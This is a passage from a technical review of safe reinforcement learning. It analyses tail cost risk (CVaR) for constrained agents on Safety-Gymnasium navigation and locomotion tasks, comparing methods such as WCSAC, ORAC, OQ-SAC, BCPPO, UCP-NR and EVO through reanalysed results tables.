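On the No Killing rule in Craftax, the Lagrangian agent of Singh and colleagues had only a thin tail of high-cost episodes. Tails are much thicker for simulated robots that have to move among hazards. Tetteh and Fleming measured these tails in October 2026 on Safety-Gymnasium navigation tasks, where a robot crosses a floor with hazards, and locomotion tasks, where a legged body runs under a speed limit. They asked how large the tail is when agents train on mean cost, and whether training can bring it within budget without giving up return.

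The test was the one described earlier, with 100 episodes per policy and a budget of 25. Training lasted a million steps, except in one set of runs, where it lasted 500,000.

### Five standard algorithms in navigation

PointGoal1 is the task of the robot described at the start, and PointGoal2 is a harder version. In PointButton1, the robot has to touch whichever of several buttons is lit. Besides hazards, Ji and colleagues provide other things to avoid, such as fragile vases and moving objects called gremlins. The robot can break several rules in one step, so the cost of a step can exceed 1.

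The last column of the table follows from the mean and CVaR_0.1. It gives the average cost of the other 90% of episodes.

| Algorithm and task | Runs | Return | Mean cost | CVaR_0.1 | Mean of other 90% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAC-Lagrangian, PointGoal1 | 3 | 25.4 | 48 | 116 | 40 |
| TRPO-Lagrangian, PointGoal1 | 3 | 25.7 | 47 | 110 | 40 |
| FOCOPS, PointGoal1 | 3 | 25.4 | 52 | 134 | 43 |
| PPO-Lagrangian, PointGoal1 | 4 | 10.2 | 55 | 229 | 36 |
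| CPO, PointGoal1 | 3 | 2.9 | 19 | 139 | 6 |
| TRPO-Lagrangian, PointGoal2 | 3 | 7.9 | 87 | 350 | 58 |
| SAC-Lagrangian, PointGoal2 | 1 | 0.0 | 51 | 455 | 6 |
| FOCOPS, PointButton1 | 3 | 11.1 | 86 | 246 | 68 |
| TRPO-Lagrangian, PointButton1 | 2 | 5.2 | 79 | 353 | 49 |

Tail costs range from 4.4 to 18.2 times the budget, and no entry is tail-safe. Only CPO is safe on average but unsafe in the tail, because every other entry's mean cost also exceeds the budget.

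The three agents with high returns on PointGoal1 have mean costs of about twice the budget, so mean cost alone is enough to show that they exceed it. They would still average 40 or more without their worst tenth of episodes. CPO's mean cost of 19 is within the budget, but its worst tenth of episodes average 139 and account for 73% of its total cost. CPO also hardly does the task, earning about a ninth of the high-return agents' return.

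Short training probably explains part of both failures. OmniSafe's *On-Policy Algorithms*, a benchmark page from a widely used software library, gives results after ten million steps instead of one million. On PointGoal1, CPO has a return of 20.5 and a mean cost of 28.8, so it no longer collapses. TRPO-Lagrangian has a return of 18.5 and a mean cost of 23.0. Tetteh and Fleming's high-return agents are more like the library's unconstrained TRPO agent, which has a return of 27.2 and a mean cost of 45.9. Their constraint had apparently not yet taken effect, so their tails of 110 to 134 are weak evidence about agents that do meet a mean budget.

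Longer training helps less on the harder tasks. After ten million steps, OmniSafe's TRPO-Lagrangian agent comes close to the mean-cost budget on PointGoal2 and PointButton1, with costs of 26 and 31, but its returns are only 4.6 and 6.9, compared with 25.6 and 30.6 for the unconstrained agent.

### Four ways of tightening the constraint

Tetteh and Fleming then tried stricter constraints on PointGoal1 and PointButton1, training 38 configurations with one seed each. These runs fall into four families.

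- **Feasibility gating** (13 runs) trains a network to predict whether a violation lies ahead. In one version, the agent pursues reward where the network predicts safety and otherwise only tries to lower the predicted danger.
- **Budget as state** (4 runs) is the Sauté approach, in which the agent observes its remaining budget.
- **A tail-driven Lagrangian** (12 runs) adjusts λ using the tail of recent episode costs instead of their mean.
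- **A quantile critic** (9 runs) predicts the distribution of future cost for each state and action, and penalises actions according to the upper part of that distribution.

All four failed in the same way. As the penalty grew, return fell towards zero, while CVaR_0.1 stayed above about 130 and often rose. On PointGoal1, none of the 17 policies in the standard test was tail-safe, and these included one trained without a constraint. In the families that use a multiplier, only settings with λ near zero kept a high return, and their mean costs were far over budget. On PointButton1, the tail-driven Lagrangian and the quantile critic gave returns near zero and tail costs of 200 to 420.

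Some of the designs have weaknesses that could produce this result. The gating network is trained to predict the larger of the current violation, which is 0 or 1, and the discounted prediction for the next state. A robot deep inside a hazard therefore gets the maximum danger score whichever way it moves, and has no incentive to leave. The tail-driven Lagrangian estimates CVaR_0.1 from the last ten episodes, so the estimate is the cost of the worst one. It also penalizes every violation equally, so a bad episode makes the agent more cautious everywhere. If the estimate never falls to 25, λ keeps rising until the reward hardly affects training.

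Tetteh and Fleming suggest that the cause is instead the placement of hazards where the robot has to pass to do the task. That could explain why safer agents get less return, but not why the agents that had lost all their return were still unsafe. A robot that starts outside every hazard on PointGoal1 and never moves has a cost of zero and is tail-safe. The stricter constraints produced policies that were worse than standing still, which points to a failure of training rather than a limit set by the task.

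### Locomotion, where several methods pass

The locomotion tasks use four simulated bodies, HalfCheetah, Hopper, Walker2d and Ant. The agent earns reward for moving fast and incurs a cost of 1 for each step above a speed limit. Tetteh and Fleming's main agent for these tasks is OQ-SAC (optimistic quantile-CVaR SAC), which they adapted from McCarthy and colleagues' ORAC.

OQ-SAC has three networks that predict future reward and three that predict the distribution of future cost, each as 16 quantiles. Training penalizes the policy by λ times the average of the four highest quantiles, which represent the worst quarter of outcomes. While collecting data, the agent shifts each action toward higher reward and lower cost, using optimistic estimates from the networks, so that the penalty does not stop it from exploring. Training also replays costly steps more often than others.

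OQ-SAC fixes the multiplier λ for each task, at 20 to 30 in locomotion and 0.06 to 0.15 in navigation, so its training does not use the budget. The value of λ determines how cautious the policy becomes, but testing is the only way to check whether the policy is cautious enough.

Each cell gives the return, mean cost and CVaR_0.1, averaged over three runs, or five for OQ-SAC on Walker2d.

| Task | OQ-SAC | SAC-Lagrangian | PPO-Lagrangian |
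|---|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah | 2,868, 0, 0 | 3,255, 308, 597 | 3,146, 548, 581 |
| Hopper | 877, 0.1, 1.0 | 1,164, 70, 97 | 517, 7.5, 18 |
| Ant | 2,656, 0.9, 0.9 | 2,909, 2.9, 6.1 | 171, 4.1, 15 |
| Walker2d | 1,617, 2.4, 10.7 | 1,273, 1.6, 6.8 | 551, 52, 54 |

OQ-SAC was tail-safe in every run on HalfCheetah, Hopper and Ant, and in four of five runs on Walker2d. The remaining Walker2d run had a tail of 28.3. SAC-Lagrangian was tail-safe in every run on Ant and Walker2d. PPO-Lagrangian was not tail-safe in at least one run on every task, although its average tail was within budget on Hopper and Ant.

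Neither the focus on the tail nor the optimism was necessary for tail safety on HalfCheetah and Hopper. Tetteh and Fleming trained one variant that averages all 16 quantiles, and so penalises mean cost, and another without the optimistic nudge. Both were tail-safe in every run on the two tasks, and on Hopper both earned more reward than the full method (1,246 and 1,162 against 877). WCSAC was also tail-safe on HalfCheetah.

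Plain Lagrangian methods could also pass when their internal target was set below the real budget. In a single-seed comparison, Tetteh and Fleming trained them with internal targets of 25, 10 and 5 but tested them all against a budget of 25. On Hopper, with a target of 5, SAC-Lagrangian had a return of 1,000 and PPO-Lagrangian a return of 1,319, both with a tail of zero. On HalfCheetah, SAC-Lagrangian passed with a target of 10 and a return of 1,693, while PPO-Lagrangian failed with every target.

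In the table, every method that passed in all its runs had a mean cost below 3. The mean/α bound guarantees that a policy with a mean cost of 2.5 or less is tail-safe, so the mean alone would have been enough to show that nearly all of these methods pass. These agents keep their worst episodes within budget by hardly ever breaking the speed limit, and none of them uses a substantial part of its budget on average.

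The severe baseline tails on HalfCheetah may also be unusual. OmniSafe's *Off-Policy Algorithms* reports a return of 2,834 and a mean cost of 0.00 for SAC-Lagrangian after the same million steps with the usual target of 25. In Tetteh and Fleming's three runs, the return had a standard deviation of 2,757, nearly as large as its average. Much of that tail therefore reflects the risk of a bad training run rather than a bad episode from an otherwise good policy.

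### How cost is concentrated in navigation

On four navigation tasks, no method was tail-safe and no average return exceeded 7. In CarButton1, a small car replaces the robot, and in PointPush1, the robot must push a box to a goal. Each cell gives the return, the mean cost, CVaR_0.1 and the ratio of CVaR_0.1 to the mean cost.

| Task | OQ-SAC | SAC-Lagrangian |
|---|---|---|
| PointGoal2 | 4.6, 58, 358, 6.2 | −0.2, 55, 475, 8.6 |
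| PointButton1 | 1.2, 99, 397, 4.0 | −2.6, 45, 245, 5.4 |
| CarButton1 | −0.7, 88, 468, 5.3 | −0.3, 49, 331, 6.8 |
| PointPush1 | −0.1, 20, 204, 10.2 | 0.0, 8, 76, 9.5 |

For OQ-SAC on PointButton1, the ratio of 4.0 means the worst tenth of episodes accounts for 40% of all cost. The remaining episodes still have an average cost of about 66, so the policy performs badly in nearly all episodes.

On PointPush1, OQ-SAC's printed ratio of 10.2 exceeds the limit of 10 set by the mean/α bound only because of rounding. The CVaR_0.1 rounds to 204, so it is at least 203.5 and the mean is at least 20.35. The mean rounds to 20, so it is below 20.5. The true ratio is therefore between 9.9 and 10. The worst tenth of episodes contains over 99% of the cost, and the other episodes have an average cost below 0.2. The return of −0.1 indicates that the robot is not delivering the box in either group.

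Tetteh and Fleming also plotted how cost builds up within episodes, using 40 further episodes from one OQ-SAC policy per task. In locomotion, the curves stay near zero. In navigation, the four costliest episodes have violations over large parts of their length rather than in one brief accident. If cost builds up evenly, an episode with a final cost of 400 passes the budget of 25 after about 63 steps, which would leave a supervisor plenty of time to intervene.

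Stopping the robot when the budget runs out would cap the tail. OmniSafe includes agents trained in episodes that end this way. On PointGoal2, the TRPO version has a return of 8.6 and a cost of exactly 25.00 with no spread, so the test episodes evidently ended at the limit too. Ending episodes there keeps the cost from exceeding the limit, and the return is slightly higher than that of the TRPO-Lagrangian agent whose tail was 350. But this safety comes from the cutoff rather than the policy, and it helps only where a robot can safely stop.

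### When the tail is controllable

Tetteh and Fleming call a tail "controllable at held return" if at least one tested policy is tail-safe and has a return comparable to that of a policy with a larger tail. They propose that this happens when a policy can reliably produce episodes that both stay within budget and earn a high return.

In 200 test episodes per policy, OQ-SAC stayed within budget in every episode on HalfCheetah and in 99.5% of episodes on Walker2d. The median return of the episodes within budget was 2,931 on HalfCheetah and 2,962 on Walker2d. On PointGoal2, the episodes within budget had almost no return. On PointButton1, only 7% of test episodes stayed within budget and had high returns.

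A second proposed sign is the shape of the cost distribution. One SAC-Lagrangian policy on HalfCheetah had separate groups of low-cost and high-cost episodes, with 85 of 200 above 250. On PointButton1 the costs were more spread out, and only six exceeded 250. This comparison is only an illustration, since it covers one policy per task.

The explanation is also close to circular. By definition, a tail-safe policy keeps more than 90% of its episodes within budget, so if its return is high, most of those episodes will usually have high returns. Counting high-return episodes that stay within budget in OQ-SAC's finished policies therefore mostly restates the result. A useful predictor would have to be measured on an agent that has not yet learned to control its tail risk.

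Tetteh and Fleming acknowledge that the pattern is only an association. Every task with a controlled tail was a locomotion task and every failure was a navigation task, so the experiments cannot separate the effect of cost structure from that of other differences between the two kinds of task. Most results come from three runs and each tail estimate from ten episodes, so they are subject to sampling error.

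The hazard-count test varies difficulty within a single task, PointGoal1. Each row of the table comes from one OQ-SAC run with λ fixed at 0.06.

| Hazards | Return | Episodes within budget | Return in those episodes | CVaR_0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 27.9 | 90% | 28.0 | 40.9 |
| 2 | −0.4 | 94% | −0.4 | 116.2 |
| 4 | 27.3 | 62% | 27.4 | 82.3 |
| 8 | 26.8 | 34% | 27.7 | 176.9 |
| 16 | 6.8 | 63% | 4.9 | 397.2 |

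With one hazard, 90% of episodes were both safe and rewarding, but the policy still failed because the other ten had an average cost of 40.9. The agent with two hazards did not learn the task. It stayed within budget more often than any other agent, but its six over-budget episodes must have had an average cost of at least 177 to produce a tail cost of 116.2. One unlucky training run can therefore change the result more than adding several hazards.

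Keeping λ fixed also limits what the test can show about controllability. With a single hazard, a slightly higher penalty might have brought the tail from 40.9 to below 25, but Tetteh and Fleming did not try one.

With eight hazards, episodes within budget returned 27.7 on average, and the others returned about 26.3, by subtraction. This suggests that the robot can earn reward without exceeding the budget. It does not show that every layout can be solved within budget, because the safe episodes may have had layouts with a clear path to the goals.

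### A navigation agent with a small tail

Four months earlier, in *Utility-Constrained Policy Optimization*, Moghimi and Ávila Pires (2026) measured over-budget episodes on many of the same tasks, with the same budget and unmodified Safety-Gymnasium settings. They trained each agent for three million steps on navigation tasks and tested five runs of 1,000 episodes each. Some of their agents constrain mean cost. Another, UCP-NR, observes its remaining budget and is penalized only for cost above it.

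On nine goal, button and push tasks, the mean-constrained agents came close to meeting their mean budget, with mean costs between 19 and 30. They went over budget in 28% to 47% of episodes, and those episodes had average costs of 44 to 67. Because more than a tenth of each agent's episodes were over budget, its worst tenth were the costliest of these, so its CVaR_0.1 is at least its average over-budget cost. None of these agents was tail-safe, which confirms Tetteh and Fleming's main finding with better-trained agents.

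The results for UCP-NR do not fit the split between locomotion and navigation. In the next table, the plain agent is a Lagrangian agent that constrains mean cost and does not observe its budget. The last column is calculated from the other figures.

| Task and agent | Return | Mean cost | Over-budget probability | Mean cost when over budget | CVaR_0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PointGoal1, plain | 28.5 | 26.2 | 38.5% | 58.3 | at least 58 |
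| PointGoal1, UCP-NR | 23.3 | 1.9 | 0.9% | 53.0 | at most 19 |
| PointPush1, plain | 20.2 | 26.3 | 41.3% | 53.2 | at least 53 |
| PointPush1, UCP-NR | 10.8 | 1.9 | 1.4% | 38.8 | at most 19 |
| PointGoal2, plain | 14.4 | 21.0 | 30.5% | 53.2 | at least 53 |
| PointGoal2, UCP-NR | 8.4 | 8.9 | 9.7% | 57.4 | about 56 |

On PointGoal1, UCP-NR is tail-safe with a return of 23.3. That is 18% below the plain agent's return but only about 9% below that of Tetteh and Fleming's high-return agents, whose tails were 110 or more. The bound covers the five runs pooled, so a single run's tail could still be over 25. Even so, Tetteh and Fleming's failure on this task appears to be due to the methods they tried and the length of their training.

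The two studies also discount differently. OQ-SAC uses a factor of 0.99, so a cost 500 steps ahead has a weight of 0.007, while Moghimi and Ávila Pires use 0.999 in navigation, which gives it a weight of 0.61. This difference alone could matter a great deal when cost in the worst episodes accumulates over hundreds of steps.

UCP-NR's tail cost on PointGoal2 is 56, far below the 297 to 475 that Tetteh and Fleming measured for their agents in the main comparison. It is still over budget, so difficult navigation remains a problem.

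These figures also partly test the proposed predictor. The plain agent stayed within budget in 62% of episodes on PointGoal1, 59% on PointPush1 and 70% on PointGoal2. UCP-NR failed on PointGoal2, the task with the most safe episodes. Moghimi and Ávila Pires do not report the return of the safe episodes separately, so the other half of the predictor remains untested.

Their other results support the idea that the tail is easier to control when violations bring little reward. A larger budget hardly raised the return in most locomotion tasks, but it did raise it in most navigation tasks, because the robot could take more direct routes. The exceptions among the navigation tasks were the Circle tasks, where the robot earns reward for moving along a circle without crossing the walls on either side. On PointCircle2, an agent that penalises only cost above the budget went over it in 0.2% of episodes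 and had a return of 43.1, compared with 42.8 for the plain agent. Because the Circle results resemble those for locomotion, the link between cost and reward probably matters more than the type of task.

Results on PointCircle2 also show that short tests can miss an agent's worst episodes. A mean-constrained agent that observes its budget exceeded it in 0.2% of episodes as well, but those episodes cost 300 on average instead of 26. A test of 100 episodes has an 82% chance of containing none of them.

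Published distributions of training-episode costs are less useful for finding such cases. OmniSafe's *Case Study* plots the episode costs of seven algorithms over ten million training steps, and finds larger extremes for PPO-Lagrangian than for the version with a PID controller. But the plots leave out points more than three standard deviations from the mean. If a policy had a cost of 200 in 5% of episodes and zero in the rest, the cutoff would be about 141, and the plot would omit every bad episode.

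### Why return belongs beside the tail

An agent that does nothing can pass a tail test, so tail results alone don't show whether an agent has learned the task. In Tetteh and Fleming's experiments, WCSAC was tail-safe in every Ant run, with a CVaR_0.1 of 4.5, but its return was −683. SAC-Lagrangian also passed, with a return of 2,909. A version of OQ-SAC with an adjustable multiplier also passed in one Ant run, with a tail of 6.1 and a return of −628.

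A low return doesn't show that an agent is safe either, as the agents with stricter constraints showed in navigation. A more skilled agent can improve on both return and safety. In *Algorithm Distillation for Safe In-Context Reinforcement Learning*, the stronger of two teacher policies had a higher return than the weaker one in every environment, and also a lower violation rate and cost. Adding a penalty that adapts during deployment reduces mean cost in all five environments, but it also reduces final return in four of them, so the lower cost alone does not show that the agent found a safer way to do the task.

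Comparing tails at similar returns avoids rewarding inactivity, but it requires deciding how close the returns must be. Tetteh and Fleming set no tolerance because reward scales differ between tasks. Whether UCP-NR controls the tail on PointGoal1 "at held return" depends on whether an 18% loss of return is acceptable. Plotting return against CVaR_0.1 for several budgets or penalties lets readers decide for themselves.

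Mean return can also mislead, because much of it may come from episodes that go over budget. Suppose a robot earns 30 in the 60% of episodes where it goes over budget and nothing in the rest. Its mean return of 18 looks respectable, but it never does the task safely. Tetteh and Fleming therefore recommend reporting how often episodes stay within budget and what return those episodes earn, along with tail risk. In their test with 16 hazards, the mean return was 6.8, but episodes within budget averaged 4.9 and those over budget averaged about 10.

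## Agents trained to limit the tail

Training on mean cost doesn't directly reward an agent for shrinking the tail of its cost distribution, so several algorithms train on a tail measure instead. In most experiments, these agents have smaller tails than agents trained on the mean. But their mean cost is usually lower by at least as much, so a stricter budget for mean cost might have achieved the same result.

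### From a predicted distribution to a penalty

Yang, Simão and colleagues (2021), in *WCSAC*, introduced an algorithm that many later papers extend or use for comparison. WCSAC stands for worst-case soft actor-critic. In an actor-critic method, one network (the actor) chooses actions, and others (the critics) predict what will follow from them. An ordinary cost critic predicts the mean discounted cost from the current state onwards. WCSAC's cost critic predicts a distribution, and the agent uses it as follows:

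1. For a state s and an action a, the critic predicts the mean Q(s, a) and the variance V(s, a) of future discounted cost.
2. Treating the distribution as Gaussian, the algorithm calculates the predicted CVaR,

$$\Gamma_\alpha(s,a)=Q(s,a)+\frac{\phi(\Phi^{-1}(\alpha))}{\alpha}\sqrt{V(s,a)},$$

   where φ and Φ are the density and cumulative distribution of a standard Gaussian.

3. The actor learns to prefer actions with high predicted reward minus λ times the predicted CVaR.
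4. The penalty weight λ rises if the predicted CVaR, averaged over states from stored experience, exceeds the budget, and falls if it is below the budget.

The factor in front of the square root is 1.755 for α = 0.1, about 0.8 for α = 0.5 and about 0.2 for α = 0.9. If the critic predicts a mean of 10 and a standard deviation of 10, the predicted CVaR_0.1 is 27.6. This exceeds a budget of 25, so λ rises, whereas a mean constraint would lower it.

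The Gaussian formula understates concentrated tails such as the 90-and-10 robot's, so later critics predict a set of quantiles instead. A quantile is the cost that a given share of outcomes fall below. To learn the 90% quantile, the critic weights outcomes above its prediction by 0.9 and outcomes below it by 0.1. The total weights above and below are equal when about one outcome in ten lies above the prediction. The predicted CVaR is the average of the highest quantiles.

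### What WCSAC achieved

Yang and colleagues measured tail risk on a Safety Gym task with a cost budget of 15, in which the hazards and goal are fixed and only the robot's starting position varies. They trained each method three times, for three million steps each time, and tested each policy for 100 episodes. They pooled the 300 episodes for each method, so each CVaR_0.1 is the mean cost of the 30 worst episodes.

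| Agent | Return | Mean cost | CVaR_0.5 | CVaR_0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAC, no constraint | 0.97 | 21.7 | 42.8 | 56.5 |
| CPO | 0.84 | 16.3 | 32.5 | 58.3 |
| SAC-Lagrangian | 0.27 | 14.3 | 28.6 | 141.8 |
| WCSAC, α = 0.9 | 0.56 | 4.2 | 8.4 | 31.4 |
| WCSAC, α = 0.5 | 0.19 | 1.8 | 3.6 | 17.9 |
| WCSAC, α = 0.1 | −0.43 | 1.4 | 2.9 | 14.3 |

SAC-Lagrangian meets the mean budget, but its CVaR_0.1 is 2.5 times that of the unconstrained agent. Only WCSAC with α = 0.1 is tail-safe, and it has the lowest return in the table.

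This agent reduces both CVaR_0.1 and mean cost by 90% compared with SAC-Lagrangian. For both agents, nearly all the cost falls in the worst tenth of episodes, so CVaR_0.1 is about ten times the mean and adds almost no information. Any agent with a mean cost of 1.5 or less would have been tail-safe. Yang and colleagues did not train SAC-Lagrangian with a mean budget that strict, so their results do not show that the tail objective was necessary.

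The agent with α = 0.9 trains on something close to the mean, yet its CVaR_0.1 is 31.4, compared with 141.8 for SAC-Lagrangian, and its return is also higher. Most of the improvement therefore came without much emphasis on the tail. Chance may also have contributed, because SAC-Lagrangian's 30 costliest episodes could all have come from one bad training run.

WCSAC also ended up far below its own limits in testing. The agents with α = 0.9 and α = 0.5 had values of 4.6 and 3.6 on the measures they were supposed to keep below 15.

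### Why the predicted tail differs from the tested one

Such gaps can arise because testing measures the total undiscounted cost of each episode, whereas during training the critic predicts discounted cost from a given state onward.

Researchers can compensate for discounting by rescaling the budget, as *BCPPO* does in its reproduction of WCSAC. With a discount factor of 0.99, an episode budget of 25 becomes a discounted budget of about 2.5. This conversion is accurate only if violations are spread evenly across the episode. A robot about to spend ten steps in a hazard has a discounted cost of 9.6, nearly four times the converted budget, even if it incurs no further cost and finishes well within the episode budget of 25.

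Conditioning on the state can hide the tail entirely. Suppose the 90-and-10 robot's cost depends only on the layout, and the critic's input from the robot's sensors identifies the layout. Ignoring discounting, the predicted CVaR at the start is 100 in one layout out of ten and zero in the others, because the cost within each layout is certain. The average over starting states is 10, so with a budget of 25, λ falls even though the CVaR_0.1 over test episodes is still 100. Averaging CVaR over training runs understates the pooled value in the same way. Yang and colleagues define a safe policy as one that satisfies the limit in every state it visits, but their update of λ uses only the average across states.

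A prediction of future cost also leaves out past cost. Unless a robot observes its running total of cost, it faces the same limit on future cost after using 20 units of its budget as after using none.

The predictions themselves can be wrong. Keswani, Jain and Bhattacharyya (2026), in *Safe Langevin Soft Actor Critic*, prove that if the predicted quantiles have a root mean square error of δ, then the error in CVaR_α is at most

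$$\frac{\delta}{\sqrt{\alpha}}.$$

The worst case occurs when all the error lies in the top share α of the distribution. If δ is 5, the predicted CVaR_0.1 could be wrong by about 16 and CVaR_0.05 by about 22. In practice δ is unknown, because calculating it requires the true quantiles.

Keswani and colleagues avoid part of the problem by using the CVaR of the actual, undiscounted costs in recent episodes to adjust λ. For the 90-and-10 robot, this CVaR would be about 100, so λ would rise. But the actor still relies on the critic to decide which actions to avoid, and the recent episodes come from a policy that keeps changing.

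The paper's main results table reports mean cost, which closely indicates CVaR_0.1 only when the mean is very low. On HalfCheetah, the agent's mean cost is 0.00, so its CVaR_0.1 must also be close to zero. On Ant, the agent has a higher return than WCSAC (3,104 against 2,846) and a lower mean cost (3.6 against 10.6), but with a mean of 3.6, its CVaR_0.1 could be anywhere between 3.6 and 36.

### Quantile critics and ORAC

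McCarthy and colleagues tested whether better exploration improves an agent trained to limit tail risk. Their agent, ORAC (optimistic risk-averse actor-critic), has several quantile critics for cost and explores optimistically, as its later adaptation OQ-SAC does.

McCarthy and colleagues lengthened each simulated time step to speed up training. They also shortened episodes to 400 steps and set the budget to 10. They trained each agent ten times for five million steps and tested each policy for 100 episodes. They strengthened WCSAC by giving it as many cost critics as ORAC and a more stable way of handling CVaR during training.

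Each cell gives the return, mean cost, CVaR_0.5 and CVaR_0.25. The costs are higher at α = 0.25, which confirms that α is the share of outcomes in the tail.

| Agent | PointGoal1 | PointButton1 |
|---|---|---|
| SAC-Lagrangian | 35.1, 15.5, 25.4, 31.0 | 14.6, 19.7, 29.4, 36.1 |
| WCSAC, α = 0.5 | 33.8, 5.0, 8.7, 11.9 | 14.2, 6.7, 11.9, 16.5 |
| ORAC, α = 0.5 | 34.2, 4.9, 8.9, 12.4 | 13.9, 5.4, 9.6, 13.2 |
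| WCSAC, α = 0.25 | 32.1, 3.9, 7.2, 10.6 | 10.1, 4.7, 8.3, 11.4 |
| ORAC, α = 0.25 | 32.8, 3.9, 7.2, 10.0 | 11.2, 4.7, 8.7, 12.7 |

On PointGoal1, training with α = 0.25 reduced CVaR_0.25 by about two-thirds compared with SAC-Lagrangian, while return fell by only 7% to 9%. That is a good tradeoff, but mean cost fell even further, by 75%. Part of the difference also arises because SAC-Lagrangian exceeded its own mean budget on both tasks. An agent trained with a mean budget of about 4 would have been a more informative comparison.

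With α = 0.5, both agents met their CVaR limit on PointGoal1, but only ORAC met it on PointButton1. With α = 0.25, only ORAC met the limit, and only on PointGoal1, with no margin. The paper does not report CVaR_0.1 for these tasks, but CVaR_0.1 is never lower than CVaR_0.25. Its average over runs is therefore above 10 for every agent except possibly ORAC with α = 0.25 on PointGoal1.

The differences between ORAC and WCSAC are small. McCarthy and colleagues call ORAC's return on PointButton1 with α = 0.25 significantly higher than WCSAC's, but the difference is 1.1, with a standard error of about 1.5 if the paper's ± values of 3.1 and 3.7 are standard deviations over ten runs.

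They also tested the agents in CityLearn, a simulation in which an agent heats or cools a building and has to prepare for random power cuts. Each episode lasts a month, the reward reflects demand on the electricity grid, and the cost reflects uncomfortable temperatures. The budget was 720, and the risk-averse agents trained on CVaR_0.05.

| Agent | Return | Mean cost | CVaR_0.05 | Uncomfortable steps during power cuts | Unmet energy demand during power cuts |
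|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAC-Lagrangian | −606 | 773 | 861 | 0.73 | 0.61 |
| WCSAC | −1,418 | 623 | 700 | 0.70 | 0.66 |
| ORAC | −1,299 | 630 | 703 | 0.65 | 0.63 |

For all three agents, CVaR_0.05 is about 12% above the mean. Training on the tail lowered costs across all episodes but did not improve the worst months relative to the average month. During power cuts, both risk-averse agents kept the temperature comfortable slightly more often but left more energy demand unmet. Ordinary operation accounts for most of a monthly total, so reducing the tail of that total may do little to improve performance during the rare events that motivated the test.

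### BCPPO's 175 training runs

*BCPPO*, from August 2026, compares seven methods on five tasks, with five training runs of a million steps for each method and task. PPO-Lagrangian, CPO and FOCOPS constrain mean cost. The three methods that target the tail are:

- CPPO, which takes its cost signal only from the costliest 5% of episodes.
- QR PPO, which predicts 32 quantiles of future cost, so that only one or two of them describe the worst 5%.
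- A reproduction of the Gaussian WCSAC.

The paper's own method, which is in neither group, trains five cost critics and penalises actions on which they disagree, because disagreement can be a sign of too little data. It scales the penalty by the multiplier λ from an ordinary mean constraint, so the penalty disappears when λ is zero.

The cost signal is artificial. Each step incurs a small cost that depends on the size of the action, plus 5 or 10 whenever the norm of the agent's vector of sensor readings exceeds 15. This threshold does not correspond to the same physical danger in each task.

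Each cell gives the return, mean cost and CVaR_0.05, with costs per time step. The budgets are 0.65 for Goal1 and Push1 and 3.4 for Ant.

| Method | Goal1 | Push1 | Ant |
|---|---|---|---|
| BCPPO | 17.4, 0.12, 0.17 | 0.7, 0.10, 0.20 | 1,287, 0.12, 0.16 |
| CPPO | 17.1, 0.02, 0.05 | 0.2, 0.13, 0.28 | 910, 0.03, 0.07 |
| QR PPO | 10.0, 0.16, 0.35 | 0.3, 0.14, 0.28 | 797, 0.05, 0.12 |
| WCSAC | 0.0, 0.01, 0.01 | −2.3, 0.61, 1.08 | −195, 3.91, 4.44 |
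| PPO-Lagrangian | 18.8, 1.46, 2.01 | 0.4, 0.44, 1.33 | 3,943, 0.48, 0.54 |
| CPO | 25.1, 1.12, 1.70 | 0.3, 0.69, 1.46 | 4,574, 0.65, 0.75 |
| FOCOPS | 16.3, 2.36, 3.46 | −0.3, 2.29, 6.20 | 3,792, 0.60, 0.67 |

On Goal1, CPPO's tail is about a fortieth of PPO-Lagrangian's, and its return is only 9% lower. However, PPO-Lagrangian's mean cost is more than twice the budget, so this result mainly shows that the PPO-Lagrangian constraint did not take effect. On Ant, the mean-trained agents' tails were already acceptable, at less than a quarter of the budget, and CPPO and QR PPO lost more than three-quarters of the return in reducing the tail further.

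On Ant, WCSAC has the largest tail and is the only method to exceed the budget, even though it is trained to limit the tail. According to the paper, the poor results in this reproduction should not be generalised, because they could come from the Gaussian model or from using published settings with an unfamiliar cost signal.

No other method has both a higher average return and a lower average CVaR_0.05 than BCPPO in any task. BCPPO is at least as good on both measures, and better on one, in 13 of 30 comparisons with other methods, but the 95% intervals favour it on both in only three of those 13. In the remaining 17 comparisons, the method with the higher average return also has the higher average CVaR_0.05.

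The disagreement penalty cannot explain all of this. On Ant, λ was positive in only 0.1% of updates, so the penalty was almost never active. In shorter training runs without the penalty, CVaR_0.05 fell from 0.41 to 0.36 on Button1 and rose from 0.52 to 0.55 on Push1.

The paper also reports that in 18 of its 175 runs, the final policy met the mean budget but its measured CVaR_0.05 exceeded that budget. Most combinations of method and task did not show this pattern. In the averages over five runs, only PPO-Lagrangian and WCSAC on Push1 clearly did.

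This count depends on only 20 test episodes per policy, so each policy's measured CVaR_0.05 is the cost of its worst episode. The 18 policies are therefore those that met the mean budget and had at least one over-budget episode. Other policies may have bad tails that did not appear in 20 episodes. Conversely, a policy that goes over budget in 1% of episodes has an 18% chance of at least one over-budget episode in 20, although its true CVaR_0.05 may be within budget.

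The low count also does not show that mean constraints usually control the tail. The 18 include only runs that met the mean budget, and on Goal1 and Button1 all three mean-trained methods fail to meet it on average. The share of runs with bad tails among those that met the budget would be more informative.

### Methods that limit how often episodes go over budget

Gao, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Extreme Value Policy Optimization for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, apply extreme value theory during training. Their algorithm, EVO, collects the episodes that cost more than average, fits a generalised Pareto distribution to the amounts by which they exceed the mean, and takes a high quantile of that distribution as a safety margin. The constraint becomes

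$$\mathbb{E}[C]+\text{margin}\le d.$$

With a budget of 25 and a mean cost of 12, a margin of 10 satisfies the constraint and a margin of 15 does not. The constraint limits VaR rather than CVaR, since it depends on one quantile and not on how much worse the episodes beyond it are.

EVO reuses data from earlier policies to get enough high costs for the fit. It multiplies each old cost by the probability of the action taken under the current policy, divided by its probability under the old policy. This correction is valid for a mean but distorts a tail. If the ratio is 2, a cost of 30 should count twice, but EVO treats it as a single cost of 60.

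Gao and colleagues describe EVO as a method with zero constraint violations. Their theorem guarantees that expected cost stays within budget after each update if the margin is large enough, though individual episodes may still exceed the budget. They tested EVO on eight tasks, with six runs of ten million steps per method. They plot mean cost and return during training, and report a score that divides average return by the share of episodes with violations. EVO has the best score on seven of the eight tasks, but a higher return can offset more frequent violations in this score.

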